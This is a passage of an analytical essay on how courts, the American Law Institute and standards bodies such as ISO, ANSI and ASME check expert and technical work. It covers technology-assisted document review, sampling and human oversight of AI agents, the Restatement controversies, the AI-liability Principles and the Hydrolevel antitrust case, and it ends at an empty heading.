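The study has limits. Grossman and Cormack picked the two teams they thought most likely to beat manual review, knowing they had achieved the best results on their requests, although the statistics were adjusted for having eleven teams to choose from. Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry. Which answers counted as right depended partly on how diligently the teams appealed, and nobody had reviewed the whole collection by hand. The study does show that in 2009 good software in expert hands could at least match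 ordinary manual review, with far less reading. It is weak evidence about any other product or team, and Grossman and Cormack cautioned that technology-assisted reviews vary in quality.

### Three rulings by one judge

Peck, who had commented on a draft of the study, relied on it in *Da Silva Moore*. He also cited the volume of email, the weakness of the alternatives, the cost and MSL's openness about its process. In an October 2011 article, he had already recommended the technology and told lawyers to treat the article as a sign of judicial approval until a court ruled. The case was fairly easy because the plaintiffs accepted the software in principle and objected to how MSL would use it.

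The plaintiffs' best objection was that the protocol set no limit on how many relevant documents could turn up in the final sample, so they could not know in advance what would count as failure. Peck thought it premature to set a limit, because a sensible one would depend on what the missing documents were and what it would cost to find them. His answer is reasonable for a single lawsuit with a judge available, but it meant that the leading case approved a way of measuring without a pass mark, and he did not supply one in his later opinions. K&L Gates' *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reported that District Judge Andrew Carter upheld the orders that April.

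In March 2015, Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto* that it was now "black letter law" that courts would let a producing party use the technology if it wished. He cited approvals by several federal courts, by state courts in Delaware and Virginia, and by the US Tax Court, which had rejected the IRS's argument that the technology was unproven. He also warned against holding the software to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, because parties would then avoid it for fear of spending more on disputes over it than they saved on review.

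The sides were reversed the next year in a discrimination case against New York City. Pauline Hyles, a city employee, wanted the city to use technology-assisted review. The city preferred keywords, citing cost and doubting that the two sides could agree on training examples. Peck (2016), in *Hyles v. City of New York*, agreed with Hyles that the software was generally cheaper and better but refused to impose it. He reasoned that the city had to search reasonably and proportionately but did not have to use the best tool. He added that refusing the technology might one day become unreasonable, but "We are not there yet." If Hyles later showed that the city's search was deficient, the city might have to search again.

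Peck wrote that Sedona Principle 6 "controls" the choice of method, using a verb that lawyers normally reserve for binding law. Hyles's lawyers had conceded that they had no authority for their request, so the principle faced little opposition. Peck was by then a declared supporter of both the principle and the technology, and no other court had to follow any of his three opinions. Courts in Ireland and England had nevertheless approved the technology by 2016, so its acceptance did not rest only on Peck's enthusiasm. An expert in the Irish case cited the 2011 study, according to a list of rulings kept by Grossman and Cormack.

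### How much the other side may see

MSL had agreed to give the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it used to train the software, along with the label its lawyers had given each one. Peck had told the company in December 2011 that it would have to. If the lawyers marked relevant emails as irrelevant, the software would learn to discard similar ones, and the plaintiffs could object only if they saw the labels. However, a party normally hands over only relevant documents, so an opponent who inspects the training set gets irrelevant ones it would never otherwise receive.

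Courts disagreed about whether to order parties to disclose their training documents. Peck writes that a federal judge in New York gave a plaintiff full access to them in 2012, while one in Indiana ruled the following year that he had no authority to do so, though he urged the company to reconsider its refusal. In a Tennessee case between Bridgestone and IBM, where the judge expected full openness, the parties reported in 2015 that some training documents marked irrelevant were relevant, the kind of mistake disclosure is meant to expose.

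Opponents of disclosure had two main arguments. Some lawyers thought the choice of training documents revealed a legal team's strategy, which American law generally protects. Grossman and Cormack argued in 2014 that seeing the training set gave the other side "false comfort". Their point is stronger for continuous active learning, in which the software keeps learning throughout the review, so the first examples have much less influence on the result. In *Rio Tinto*, Peck noted that an opponent could instead rely on an estimate of recall, gaps in what it received, and samples of the discarded documents. EDRM's *A Case Where TAR Wasn't Required May Be the Best Case* (2022) still used *Hyles* to discuss how much involvement a producing party should have to accept.

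Sampling the result seems the better check, because it measures what the opponent cares about. But the producing party's own lawyers label the sample, and they can make the same mistakes there as when training the software. An opponent therefore needs to see the sampled documents as well as the final percentage. The parties in *Rio Tinto* agreed to disclose all the non-privileged documents in the random samples they used to measure the software.

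### Generative and agentic review

With generative review tools, a lawyer describes what counts as relevant in a written prompt instead of supplying labelled examples, and a language model labels each document. The result is still a set of labels on a fixed collection, so lawyers can check it with a random sample as before. *Prompting Change with GenAI*, an earlier proof-of-concept study by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, argued for collecting such data before lawyers relied on the tools.

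In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a larger test on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. It compared a generative tool from the software company Relativity with the same company's older learning software, assisted by human reviewers (a team of 24, according to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*). *Results Are In*, Keeling's post on Relativity's own blog, says the law firm deliberately chose a difficult set of documents. An independent expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. Against those labels, the generative tool had 87.7 percent recall (interval 77.9 to 94.2 percent) and the older process had 64.4 percent (52.3 to 75.3 percent). The intervals were wide because the sample contained only 73 relevant documents. The older process had higher precision, at 39.2 percent against 28.6 percent.

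Redgrave shared its data, and Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, found that the headline figures measured different things. The figure for the older process counted a document only if a human reviewer also approved it, while the generative tool's figure counted every document the tool flagged. When both required a reviewer's approval, recall was 64 percent for the older software and 59.5 percent for the generative tool. Without that requirement, recall was 97.2 and 88 percent respectively, but the older software had by then put forward 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, which makes high recall easy to reach.

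The reviewers also rejected 34 percent of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61 percent of those the reviewers had accepted. Much of the apparent difference between the tools therefore came from disagreement between the reviewers and the expert.

Cormack and Grossman have an interest in the outcome, since they also reported that a learning method of their own, after training on 2,000 labelled documents, did as well as the generative tool, but their objection to the comparison still holds. They also identified two practical problems. First, the generative tool sorts documents into a few categories instead of giving them fine-grained scores, which left only two usable cut-offs and no principled way to choose between them. Second, Redgrave kept its prompts confidential.

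Keeping prompts confidential could revive the old argument about training sets, because a badly worded prompt can mislead a tool just as mislabelled examples can. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that at least one New York court has given a litigant's prompts conditional protection as trial preparation material. Practitioners have begun to write guidance on generative review. Burges Salmon's *AI in document review best practices and lessons learned* mentions a draft guide, written to supplement an existing guide to active learning from ILTA, a legal technology association.

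Agentic tools, which carry out several stages of a review by themselves, have had much less testing. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) describes how one early misclassification can spread unnoticed through later steps and spoil a whole privilege review. It proposes having the agent refer documents to a lawyer when its uncertainty passes a set threshold. In a preliminary simulation on invented documents, this cut the risk of disclosing privileged material by up to 61 percent compared with a fully autonomous agent, while lawyers saw fewer than a quarter of the documents. The result makes the method worth testing on real cases. The method depends on the agent being uncertain when it is wrong, which may be less likely with real documents than with invented ones.

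### What carries over to AI agents

Several habits from document review should suit agents. Peck wrote that he might be less interested in the science inside the "black box" than in whether it found relevant documents with high recall and precision, and lawyers learned to supervise software they could not explain. They compared it with the realistic alternative, tired people reading email, rather than with perfection. They also looked for errors among the documents that nobody would otherwise have read. A company whose agent answers suppliers' emails and refers doubtful ones to staff could likewise sample the emails that the agent did not refer.

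The measurement itself will carry over less well. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, says technology-assisted review succeeded because the set of documents was fixed, people could establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard was a rate. Williams argues that generative drafting meets none of these conditions. Finding what a brief has left out can take as much work as writing it, each brief is a one-off, and a single invented case is a serious failure however good the average. Agents are a further complication because their results also depend on outside data and on hand-offs between tools.

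This is right about drafting but somewhat too pessimistic about routine work. An agent's log of last month's emails is a fixed collection, and staff can sample it. The sample is weaker evidence about next month, when the model, the tools or the tasks may have changed. Sampling is also poor at finding rare disasters. If nine of the 900,000 emails an agent handled without referral had sent money to a fraudster, a sample of 2,400 would probably contain none of them. Even if the sample did contain one, the money would already be gone, whereas a party that misses a document can usually search again.

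Discovery also involved people who had a reason to check the work. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* had a technical consultant and wanted to find faults in MSL's process, and Peck was ready to order another round of training, or "five or 500", if they found any. By contrast, an agent's owner may be content with quick, cheap work, and the people it harms may have no access to its records. If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant's letter, the applicant will probably never find out, and no judge will be supervising the process.

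## Restatement and reform: the American Law Institute

Outside discovery, judges usually examine a product or a decision only after someone has been harmed and sued. In the United States, most such cases fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and has been developed by judges largely case by case. The American Law Institute (ALI) has worked on restating tort law since its early years, and some of its texts have changed the law they were meant to describe.

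### From the Reporters' draft to the members' vote

The institute's Director proposes each project and chooses its Reporters, the legal scholars who write the drafts. The Council or its Executive Committee must approve both. Most projects have two to five Reporters, who begin with a Preliminary Draft of part of the subject and send it to three groups for comment. Advisers are judges, practising lawyers and scholars whom the Director picks for their knowledge or perspective. Liaisons represent organisations with a stake in the subject. The Members Consultative Group is open to any member of the institute, expert or not. *How ALI Works*, on the institute's ALI Adviser site, treats the non-experts as useful because they read a draft as its eventual audience would.

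All three groups can argue with the Reporters, but none can overrule them. June Besek, who followed the copyright project for the American Bar Association, said on the Federalist Society panel *The ALI Copyright Project* that advisers "can't compel changes".

Only the Council and the membership can refuse a draft. According to the American Law Institute's *Project Life Cycle*, the Reporters revise their text into a Council Draft, which the Council either returns or passes on to the members as a Tentative Draft. The members debate and vote on it at the Annual Meeting in May, and they can approve some sections and send others back. An approved section is the institute's official position, and lawyers may cite it in court, sometimes years before the finished volume appears.

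In 2026 the Council held back more of the drafts than the members did. In January it considered six drafts, approved three in full and two in part, and returned the opening chapter of a Restatement on election litigation, according to the spring issue of the American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026). In May the members approved almost everything put to them and held back one section on corporate governance, according to the summer issue of the *ALI Reporter* (2026).

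Under a Council rule, Reporters and Advisers are expected, like ordinary members, to "leave their clients at the door". The rule can stop a lawyer from arguing a client's case in bad faith, but it does little about views the lawyer sincerely holds. A lawyer who has defended insurers for thirty years may think that insurers are usually right, and can obey the rule without changing that view.

### Description and reform

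Each Restatement has three parts: short numbered rules called the black letter, Comments that explain the rules, and Reporters' Notes that discuss the cases and statutes behind them. The black letter and Comments express the institute's position. The Notes are the work of the Reporters, who are professors, and may include their personal views, so a judge who quotes a Note is not quoting the institute.

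In its style manual, the institute tells the Reporters of a Restatement to state explicitly when they depart from the rule that most states follow, and to explain why. The institute writes Principles mainly for legislatures, agencies and private organisations. According to USLegal, a legal reference site, a model code prescribes the law as it shall be, while Principles express the law as it should be.

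Under the same scheme, a Restatement should express the law as it is, but the official definition also admits law that "might appropriately be stated by a court", which can include a rule no court has stated before. Suppose 26 states follow an old rule, but the 10 that have considered the question recently have all abandoned it. A Reporter who counts states will restate the old rule, while one who thinks like a judge may well choose the new one, because a judge would ask which rule had the better reasons and where the cases were heading. Herbert Wechsler, a former Director, defended the second approach, and Wood quoted him in her 2026 letter to the senators. The approach is reasonable for law that judges keep revising, but readers of a black-letter rule cannot tell how many courts have adopted it without checking the notes.

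### Section 402A and the alternative-design test

Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, is the best-known case of a Restatement going beyond existing law. Until then, a person injured by a product usually had to prove that the maker was negligent or rely on a warranty, a contractual promise that often protected only the buyer. In 1961 William Prosser, the Reporter, first proposed that sellers of defective food should be liable without proof of negligence, a rule that a fair number of cases already supported. He then extended the draft to products for intimate bodily use, such as cosmetics, and in 1964 to every kind of product. He had very little precedent for this last step. The most important was *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, in which the California Supreme Court held the maker of a power tool strictly liable in 1963.

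In its final form, section 402A made a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to its user, however careful the seller had been. The section did not accurately describe American law when the institute published it, but it did about fifteen years later, by the late 1970s, when most states had adopted it or something close to it. The Restatement was only partly responsible for this change, since courts in New Jersey and California had begun to move toward strict liability before it appeared, but it gave other courts a ready-made rule backed by a respected institution.

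Section 402A suited products with manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that exploded. It was harder to apply when the product was made as intended and the complaint was about its design. The test in its comments was whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, but few consumers have any expectation about how a car's fuel tank should perform in a collision at a given speed.

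The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, replaced that question in most design cases. Its Reporters, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, defined a design as defective when the seller could have reduced the foreseeable risks with a "reasonable alternative design" and its absence left the product not reasonably safe. A carpenter who loses a finger to a table saw would normally have to show that a practicable guard existed and would have prevented or reduced the injury at acceptable cost, which usually means paying an expert witness. Manufacturers liked the test because it stopped juries from finding a design defective without being shown a better one. Plaintiffs' lawyers objected that the expense kept people with good claims out of court.

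Henderson and Twerski maintained that most states already required such proof, at least in substance. In 1997 the Connecticut Supreme Court, after considering the draft and doing its own survey, concluded that most states did not, and it refused to follow the institute. The highest courts of New Hampshire and Florida later refused too. Pennsylvania's did the same in 2014, in a decision that is part of the background to its later ruling on industry standards in *Sullivan v. Werner*. Iowa's supreme court adopted the test in 2002. Wisconsin's rejected it in 2001, but the state legislature enacted a version of it ten years later.

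The two rules had opposite political leanings, since section 402A helped injured people and the later test helped manufacturers. State courts decided for themselves whether to adopt each one. Timing probably explains much of the difference in how courts received them. In 1965 judges had few settled rules to give up, but by 1998 they had three decades of their own decisions under section 402A.

### How much courts rely on Restatements

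Citation counts are the usual measure of the institute's influence. By its own tallies, published American cases had cited its work more than 150,000 times before 2010. The total is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because courts also cite sections they reject, and many judges add a Restatement to a string of authorities for a point nobody disputes.

Formal adoptions are rarer and more informative. In *Christakos v. Boyadjis* (2026), a woman and her daughter sued the lawyer who had drawn up wills for two brothers in their family, saying that his mistakes had cost them part of the inheritance. The New Jersey Supreme Court adopted a Restatement's test for when a lawyer owes a duty to someone who is not a client, and under that test it ruled against the brothers' niece. Courts sometimes adopt parts of a Restatement before it is finished. The American Law Institute reports that Hawaii's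 supreme court has already adopted the approach to punitive damages in a Restatement whose last sections the members approved only in May 2026.

Influence of this kind gives outsiders a reason to care what a draft contains, and since about 2015 opposition has become more organised.

### Justice Scalia and the state legislatures

In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the US Supreme Court ordered Nebraska, which had taken more than its share of water from the Republican River, to pay for Kansas's loss and hand over part of its own gain. For the award of gain, the majority relied partly on a section of the Restatement (Third) of Restitution that allows this remedy for a deliberate breach of contract. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented from that part of the decision. He thought the section had little support in earlier cases, and called modern Restatements "of questionable value" because their writers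 had stopped describing the law and instead set out what they wished it to be. He thought such a section deserved no weight as evidence of current law, and no more weight on what the law should be than the opinion of any respected lawyer or scholar.

Opponents of the institute have quoted the passage ever since. The American Tort Reform Association, which lobbies for limits on civil liability, quotes it in *From Legal Scholarship to Legal Advocacy*. The passage is less hostile than it sounds, since Wood also places Restatements on a level with treatises and law review articles. Scalia and Wood differ on whether judges treat Restatements that way in practice, and the majority's use of the restitution section suggests that Scalia had some reason to worry.

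The Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance brought state legislatures into the argument. The institute began the work in 2010 as a Principles project, and the ALI Adviser's *Liability Insurance Restatement* dates the first Preliminary Draft to 2011. In 2014 the institute turned the project into a Restatement, which made its recommendations look more like existing law. Insurers objected to several rules, including one that would have let courts look beyond the plain meaning of a policy's wording more readily than most states allowed. The institute postponed the final vote from 2017 to 2018 and changed that rule, but insurers still opposed the result.

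Legislatures responded quickly. Ohio declared in 2018 that the Restatement was not the state's public policy. North Dakota barred anyone from giving it weight as an authority on the state's insurance law, and Texas provided more broadly that the institute's Restatements were not controlling in its courts. The American Tort Reform Association's *American Law Institute* also lists a Missouri bill on secondary sources in general.

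David Levi, the institute's president until May 2026, considers these "unfair attacks" that the project's opponents orchestrated. He writes in the spring newsletter that the Restatement has since become a standard text. Insurers certainly had a financial interest, and Texas was legislating against a danger that did not exist, since a Restatement binds a court only if the court chooses to follow it. Still, a legislature is entitled to override judge-made law, whether before or after judges adopt it. North Dakota's ban is harder to defend. A judge there can still adopt the same rule for the same reasons, as long as the opinion does not rely on the institute as authority, and litigants learn less about where the reasoning came from.

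### The Copyright Restatement

Unlike insurance law, which is at least partly made by judges, copyright law in the United States comes almost entirely from a federal statute, and the institute's decision to restate it drew objections from the start. Christopher Sprigman led the project with four Associate Reporters. Wolters Kluwer's post *Mass Resignations Call into Question Legitimacy of ALI Copyright Restatement* collects the complaints and argues the critics' side. In 2015 a group of copyright industry organisations wrote that Sprigman had consistently favoured a narrow scope for copyright. They cited a memo in which he told the institute's leaders that Congress was slow to act and that a Restatement could help in "shaping the law that we have" and perhaps a future reform.

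Government officials were also uneasy. Karyn Temple, then head of the US Copyright Office, warned in 2018 that the institute was creating a "pseudo-version of the Copyright Act" and urged it to suspend the work. Her successor, Shira Perlmutter, wrote in 2021 that because the process was poorly documented, some Advisers wondered how much the Reporters' own preferences were shaping the text.

The most contentious subjects came last. In spring 2025, between the Council's final vote and the members' vote, 23 participants resigned. In one letter, a group of copyright professors that included Jane Ginsburg and David Nimmer described a "revisionist agenda" that courts could not trust. The American Bar Association's intellectual property section called the text unbalanced. The Intellectual Property Owners Association said that in many places it adopted minority readings of the law without clearly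 stating the majority rule. The members still approved the final sections that May, by what Wood calls an overwhelming vote.

Thom Tillis and Adam Schiff, the senators who lead the U.S. Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property (2026), wrote to Wood the following February that "over one third of the participants" had resigned, a figure they took from the Wolters Kluwer post. Wood replied that 23 of more than 180 had resigned, or about 13 percent.

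Both figures can be right, because Wood's total includes more than 120 members of the consultative group, which anyone in the institute could join. Without them, about 60 Advisers and Liaisons remain, and 23 is 38 percent of 60. Neither side sets out this calculation, which assumes that nearly everyone who left was an Adviser or a Liaison. That assumption is consistent with the letters, since 14 Advisers and Liaisons signed one of them. Six of those who resigned were Liaisons, and Wood names six organisations that the institute had invited to send one, so it may have lost all its Liaisons, though most of the Advisers stayed. The smaller total is better for judging whether specialists trusted the text, because members needed no knowledge of copyright to join the consultative group.

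The senators also complained that the Reporters had "virtually unlimited discretion" over the wording and could ignore Advisers, case law and the Copyright Office. Wood answered that the Reporters had often revised the text in response to comments, and that the comments sometimes conflicted. Drafts had gone to the Council more than ten times and to the members at five Annual Meetings. Where reasonable lawyers disagreed, she wrote, the Restatement described the opposing view and cited the contrary authority. This directly contradicts what the Intellectual Property Owners Association had said. It should be possible to settle the point by comparing the disputed sections with the cases, but Wood discussed the text only in general terms in her letter.

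Tillis and Schiff asked what share of the Council and the membership knew copyright law. Wood gave no figure. She argued that a broad membership guards against bias and produces a text that generalist judges can understand. Her second point is convincing, because a retired trial judge is well placed to tell whether a rule on fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission, is clear enough to apply. But that judge has to rely on specialists to know whether the rule is accurate, and in this case the specialists disagreed. Participants who were not members could not vote and needed permission to address the meeting.

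Wood's argument about statutes was stronger. The institute had already restated other fields where federal statutes are important, such as foreign relations and American Indian law. Courts also disagree about what the Copyright Act means, just as they disagree about older judge-made rules. A text that sorts out their interpretations can be useful even though it doesn't replace the statute.

Some of those who resigned had asked for a notice that the text did not reflect every participant's views. One Adviser, Simon Barsky, would also have accepted a change of label from Restatement to Principles. Wood refused both, saying that readers already understand a Restatement to be the judgment of the whole membership. The Sedona Conference risks less with its routine disclaimer because it presents its texts as compromises, whereas a Restatement is valuable to a litigant largely because it appears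 to be the law.

### Schwartz and Scott on private legislatures

The American law professors Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott had analysed the problem of uninformed voters thirty years earlier in *The Political Economy of Private Legislatures* (1995). They studied the ALI and what is now the Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers appointed by the states to draft statutes for every state to enact. The two bodies jointly sponsor the Uniform Commercial Code, the main American statute on sales, payments and secured lending.

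Schwartz and Scott borrowed their method from political scientists who model congressional committees. They assumed that ordinary members want good law but know little about most subjects they vote on. The members are unpaid and meet rarely, so they have little reason to learn more. A small drafting group knows the subject well and often wants more change than the typical member. Interest groups also know the subject, but they share information only in a form that helps their case. The members therefore cannot easily find out what a proposal would do.

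A voter in this position can follow the experts when they agree, but when they disagree publicly, the safe choice is to keep the existing law. Schwartz and Scott therefore expected private legislatures to favour the status quo and to reject or dilute ambitious reforms.

Their most interesting prediction is about when rules will be vague and when they will be precise. For example, a vague rule might require a lender that repossesses a car after missed payments to sell it in a "reasonable" manner, while a precise one might allow a sale ten days after written notice. When no strong interest group takes part, reform-minded scholars will tend towards the vague rule, because they can agree to it without knowing exactly what it will do and judges can develop it later. Rival interest groups of equal strength will also produce vague wording, or no rule at all, because neither will accept the other's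 precise rule. But if lenders dominate the process, they will want the precise rule, since it secures their advantage and leaves judges little room to take it back. Schwartz and Scott found support in the Uniform Commercial Code, where the article on secured lending, a subject of intense interest to banks, has many more precise rules than the article on sales.

Defenders of the institute could reply that precise rules may suit some subjects better than others. A bank that lends against a warehouse full of stock needs to know in advance whether its claim will hold up, as do the other creditors, while sales of goods vary too much for one rule to fit them all. Precision alone is therefore weak evidence of capture. The capture theory also fits uniform statutes better than Restatements. Judges have to apply a captured statute once a legislature enacts it, but Connecticut's judges were free to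 decline to adopt the Restatement's alternative-design test. Legislators also vote on subjects they do not understand and get much of their information from lobbyists, so the shortcomings of private bodies are not by themselves a reason to prefer public ones.

The disputes above partly support the theory. Section 402A was a vague standard that a scholar promoted before manufacturers had organised against it, as Schwartz and Scott would expect. The alternative-design test was more precise and helped a well-organised group, though plaintiffs' lawyers were well organised too. The copyright dispute fits the theory least well. Experts publicly resigned just before the vote, which should have made uninformed members cautious, but the members approved the text anyway. They may have trusted the Reporters more than the model allows, or been unwilling to discard ten years of drafting. In either case,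 the Annual Meeting vote would be a weaker check than if caution alone guided members.

### The project on liability for AI

The Council approved Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence in October 2024. In the American Law Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the project's Reporter, Mark Geistfeld of New York University, explained that there was not yet enough case law to restate, since the first lawsuits over chatbots and similar systems mostly concerned copyright and privacy. In a 2026 interview that Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) summarises, he said the aim was to find out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". Calling the result Principles makes clear that the institute is recommending rules, which avoids the complaint against its copyright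 project that it was presenting recommendations as settled law.

Geistfeld now shares the work with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, listed as a second Reporter in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The project's page, the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, names the participants without giving their roles. The first group listed, apparently the 49 Advisers, includes eight current or retired judges, one of them Paul Grimm, who applied Sedona's search guidance to Creative Pipe in 2008. It also includes plaintiffs' lawyers and six people who work for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Google. The Reporters need people who know how developers test and release their models. But if these six are Advisers, the institute expects them to set aside their clients' interests, and their client is an employer that the finished rules could make liable.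 Seating them as Liaisons, who openly represent an interest, would be more candid.

For now the project covers only physical harm, meaning bodily injury and damage to property. The institute left out copyright, defamation and privacy because it has separate Restatements on them, and said it might consider a wider approach later. This keeps the work manageable but excludes much of what AI agents do. If an agent gives a fitter faulty instructions and a new dishwasher floods the kitchen, the project covers the owner's claim. If the agent buys the wrong model or pays a fraudster, the loss is only financial, and the Principles will not address it. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft legal statement on AI harms is wider and includes false statements by chatbots, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*.

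The Advisers and consultative group discussed a second Preliminary Draft online on 26 June 2026. The draft contains the first five sections of an opening chapter and three sections of another. The opening chapter is almost entirely new because the Reporters have rebuilt the project around AI models and systems instead of computer algorithms. Changing the basic subject twenty months after the launch shows how unsettled the work still is, though it was probably better to do so before a vote than after.

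The three other sections consider whether an AI system is a product or a service. Under American law, the seller of a defective product can be liable without negligence, as in section 402A, while a person harmed by a service must usually prove that the provider was negligent. An AI agent that runs on its developer's computers and is sold by monthly subscription has features of both. The June draft does not yet define what would make an AI product defective.

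That definition will reopen the argument about the two product Restatements. An article posted on The ALI Adviser, *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, says that the Third Restatement treats a malfunction as a departure from the maker's design and so in effect discards section 402A's test of consumer expectations. The older test could matter a great deal for AI, because a robot's software may match its design exactly and still make the robot drop a crate on someone, which the buyer would not expect. Under the alternative-design test, the injured person would have to show how the developer should have built or trained the model, which the developer may not know. Another article on the site defends negligence as the main basis for claims over the development and release of general-purpose models. A third warns that strict liability would make compensation through insurance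 much more expensive. The site's posts do not necessarily represent the institute's position.

If negligence plays a large part in the Principles, the Reporters will have to decide what reasonable care involves. Geistfeld's interview covered testing, monitoring and guardrails, and how to divide responsibility among a model's developer, the firms that build it into products, and the people who use it. These topics are close to questions of agent oversight, but the published description of the June draft mentions no section on them.

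The law firm Ballard Spahr writes that the preliminary drafts are already influencing legal and academic discussion. The institute gives Preliminary Drafts only to participants and the Council, so any such influence is private. The Council considered no AI draft in January 2026, nor did the members in May, and the next project meeting was set for 30 October in Philadelphia. The members vote only at Annual Meetings, so a court could not cite any part of the Principles as the institute's position before May 2027.

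## Balance: who controls technical standards committees

Unlike the American Law Institute, a technical standards committee lets its members represent their employers, and it relies on procedural rules to stop any one group from taking over. Two cases in which such rules failed reached the US Supreme Court in the 1980s, and critics argue that the committees now writing AI standards have similar weaknesses.

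### From proposal to published standard

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, take most standards through the same stages. Suppose a national standards body proposes a standard for the logs that AI agents keep. The members of the relevant committee, which are also national bodies, vote on the proposal. The proposal goes ahead if it gets two thirds of the votes and at least four or five countries, depending on the committee's size, commit to sending experts.

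The experts form a working group and write a working draft. At this stage they speak for themselves and not for their countries, and the convenor who runs the group judges when they have reached consensus. The text then becomes a committee draft, and the national bodies comment on it. One country might object that the instruction for firms to keep logs "for a suitable period" is too vague, and propose six months instead. The committee revises the text until its members broadly agree.

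In the public enquiry that follows, every ISO member country has twelve weeks to comment and vote. The committee responds to the comments, and if it makes technical changes, the countries vote again on a final draft. After publication, ISO asks its members at least every five years whether to keep, revise or withdraw the standard. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC follow a similar path. According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), anyone in a member country with a stake in the subject can comment at the enquiry stage, even if they don't belong to the national body.

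An ISO draft has to pass two tests in the ballot. At least two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes submitted without technical reasons. Suppose 28 countries vote, all of them participating members, with 20 in favour and 8 against. The share in favour is 20/28, or 71.4 percent, which passes the first test, but the share against is 8/28, or 28.6 percent, which fails the second, so the draft is rejected. If one of the 8 had voted in favour instead, the draft would have passed 21 to 7, with exactly a quarter against.

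When the participating members cast all the votes, a draft in effect needs three quarters in favour, so the two-thirds test makes no difference. The test matters when countries outside the committee vote too, because it prevents them from outvoting the participating members. If 16 participating members split 10 to 6 and 24 other countries all vote yes, only 15 percent of the votes are against, but the draft still fails because 62.5 percent support among participating members is less than two thirds.

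These thresholds protect a minority of countries, but not a minority interest such as consumers if manufacturers have persuaded most of the national bodies.

ANSI (2025) deals with interests more directly, requiring American standards developers to open participation to everyone with a direct and material interest, without undue financial barriers. Anyone with such an interest may state a position and the reasons for it, have the committee consider it, and appeal. Committees must also balance categories of interest, such as producers and users. Usually, no category may fill more than a third of the seats on a committee for safety standards, or a majority of the seats on other committees. A separate rule against dominance forbids any person or group from using superior strength or numbers to prevent fair consideration of other views. A committee could meet the seat limits and still break this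 rule, for instance if the producers' engineers wrote every draft and the other members rarely attended.

IACET (2026), an association that sets standards for training, explains that ANSI accreditation covers a developer's procedures. ANSI does not certify that the resulting standard is good. It also relies partly on developers to report their own compliance. In early 2026, ANSI (2026) told every accredited developer to return a form confirming its compliance with the current requirements or risk its accreditation.

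### Hydrolevel and the power to interpret

A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which 46 states had adopted, therefore required a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to a certain level. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 one of its important customers, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched to Hydrolevel's device, which waited briefly before cutting off the fuel so that bubbling water would not trigger it by mistake.

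John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of ASME's boiler code. He met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurer whose parent company bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. They drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it so that the answer would be no. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff followed their normal routine and passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply.

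Hardin treated the reply as "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the whole subcommittee. It still went out on ASME's letterhead, signed by an employee who had not checked it. The reply warned that with a time delay there was no assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. This was wrong, because an installer could mount the device a little higher. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

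Hydrolevel's 1972 complaint went back to the same subcommittee, which James now chaired. The main committee eventually wrote that the code did not forbid time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested, and customers remained reluctant. ASME investigated after a newspaper article in 1974 and concluded that its officials had acted properly. It did not discover that James had helped write the original question. He revealed this the next year in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets, apart from the lawsuit itself, for salvage value.

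In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that the letter had done damage because customers trusted ASME. An organisation that lends its officers its reputation is therefore liable for how they use that apparent authority, even if they act only for their own employers. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed only with the result, so the rule had five votes. The majority also cited a 1973 memo in which a McDonnell & Miller executive praised James's skill in getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products".

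Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. One fraudulent answer had led to an initial judgment of about $7.5 million against ASME, while the companies that benefited from the answer had settled for $800,000 in total. He worried that ASME would stop answering questions to protect itself. The appeals court had already found the damages excessive, and after a retrial the case settled for $4.75 million.

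ASME kept answering questions and began publishing its written interpretations, and the extra scrutiny exposed a few that needed correction. Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, describes how other organisations became more cautious. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) now gives a formal interpretation only if the question has a yes-or-no answer and the whole technical panel votes on it, so most of its answers are informal staff opinions. Powell was partly right, because official answers became harder to get, but it also became much harder for one officer to fake them. In 2004 Congress exempted registered standards organisations from triple damages, which addressed much of his concern about cost.

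### Allied Tube and the packed meeting

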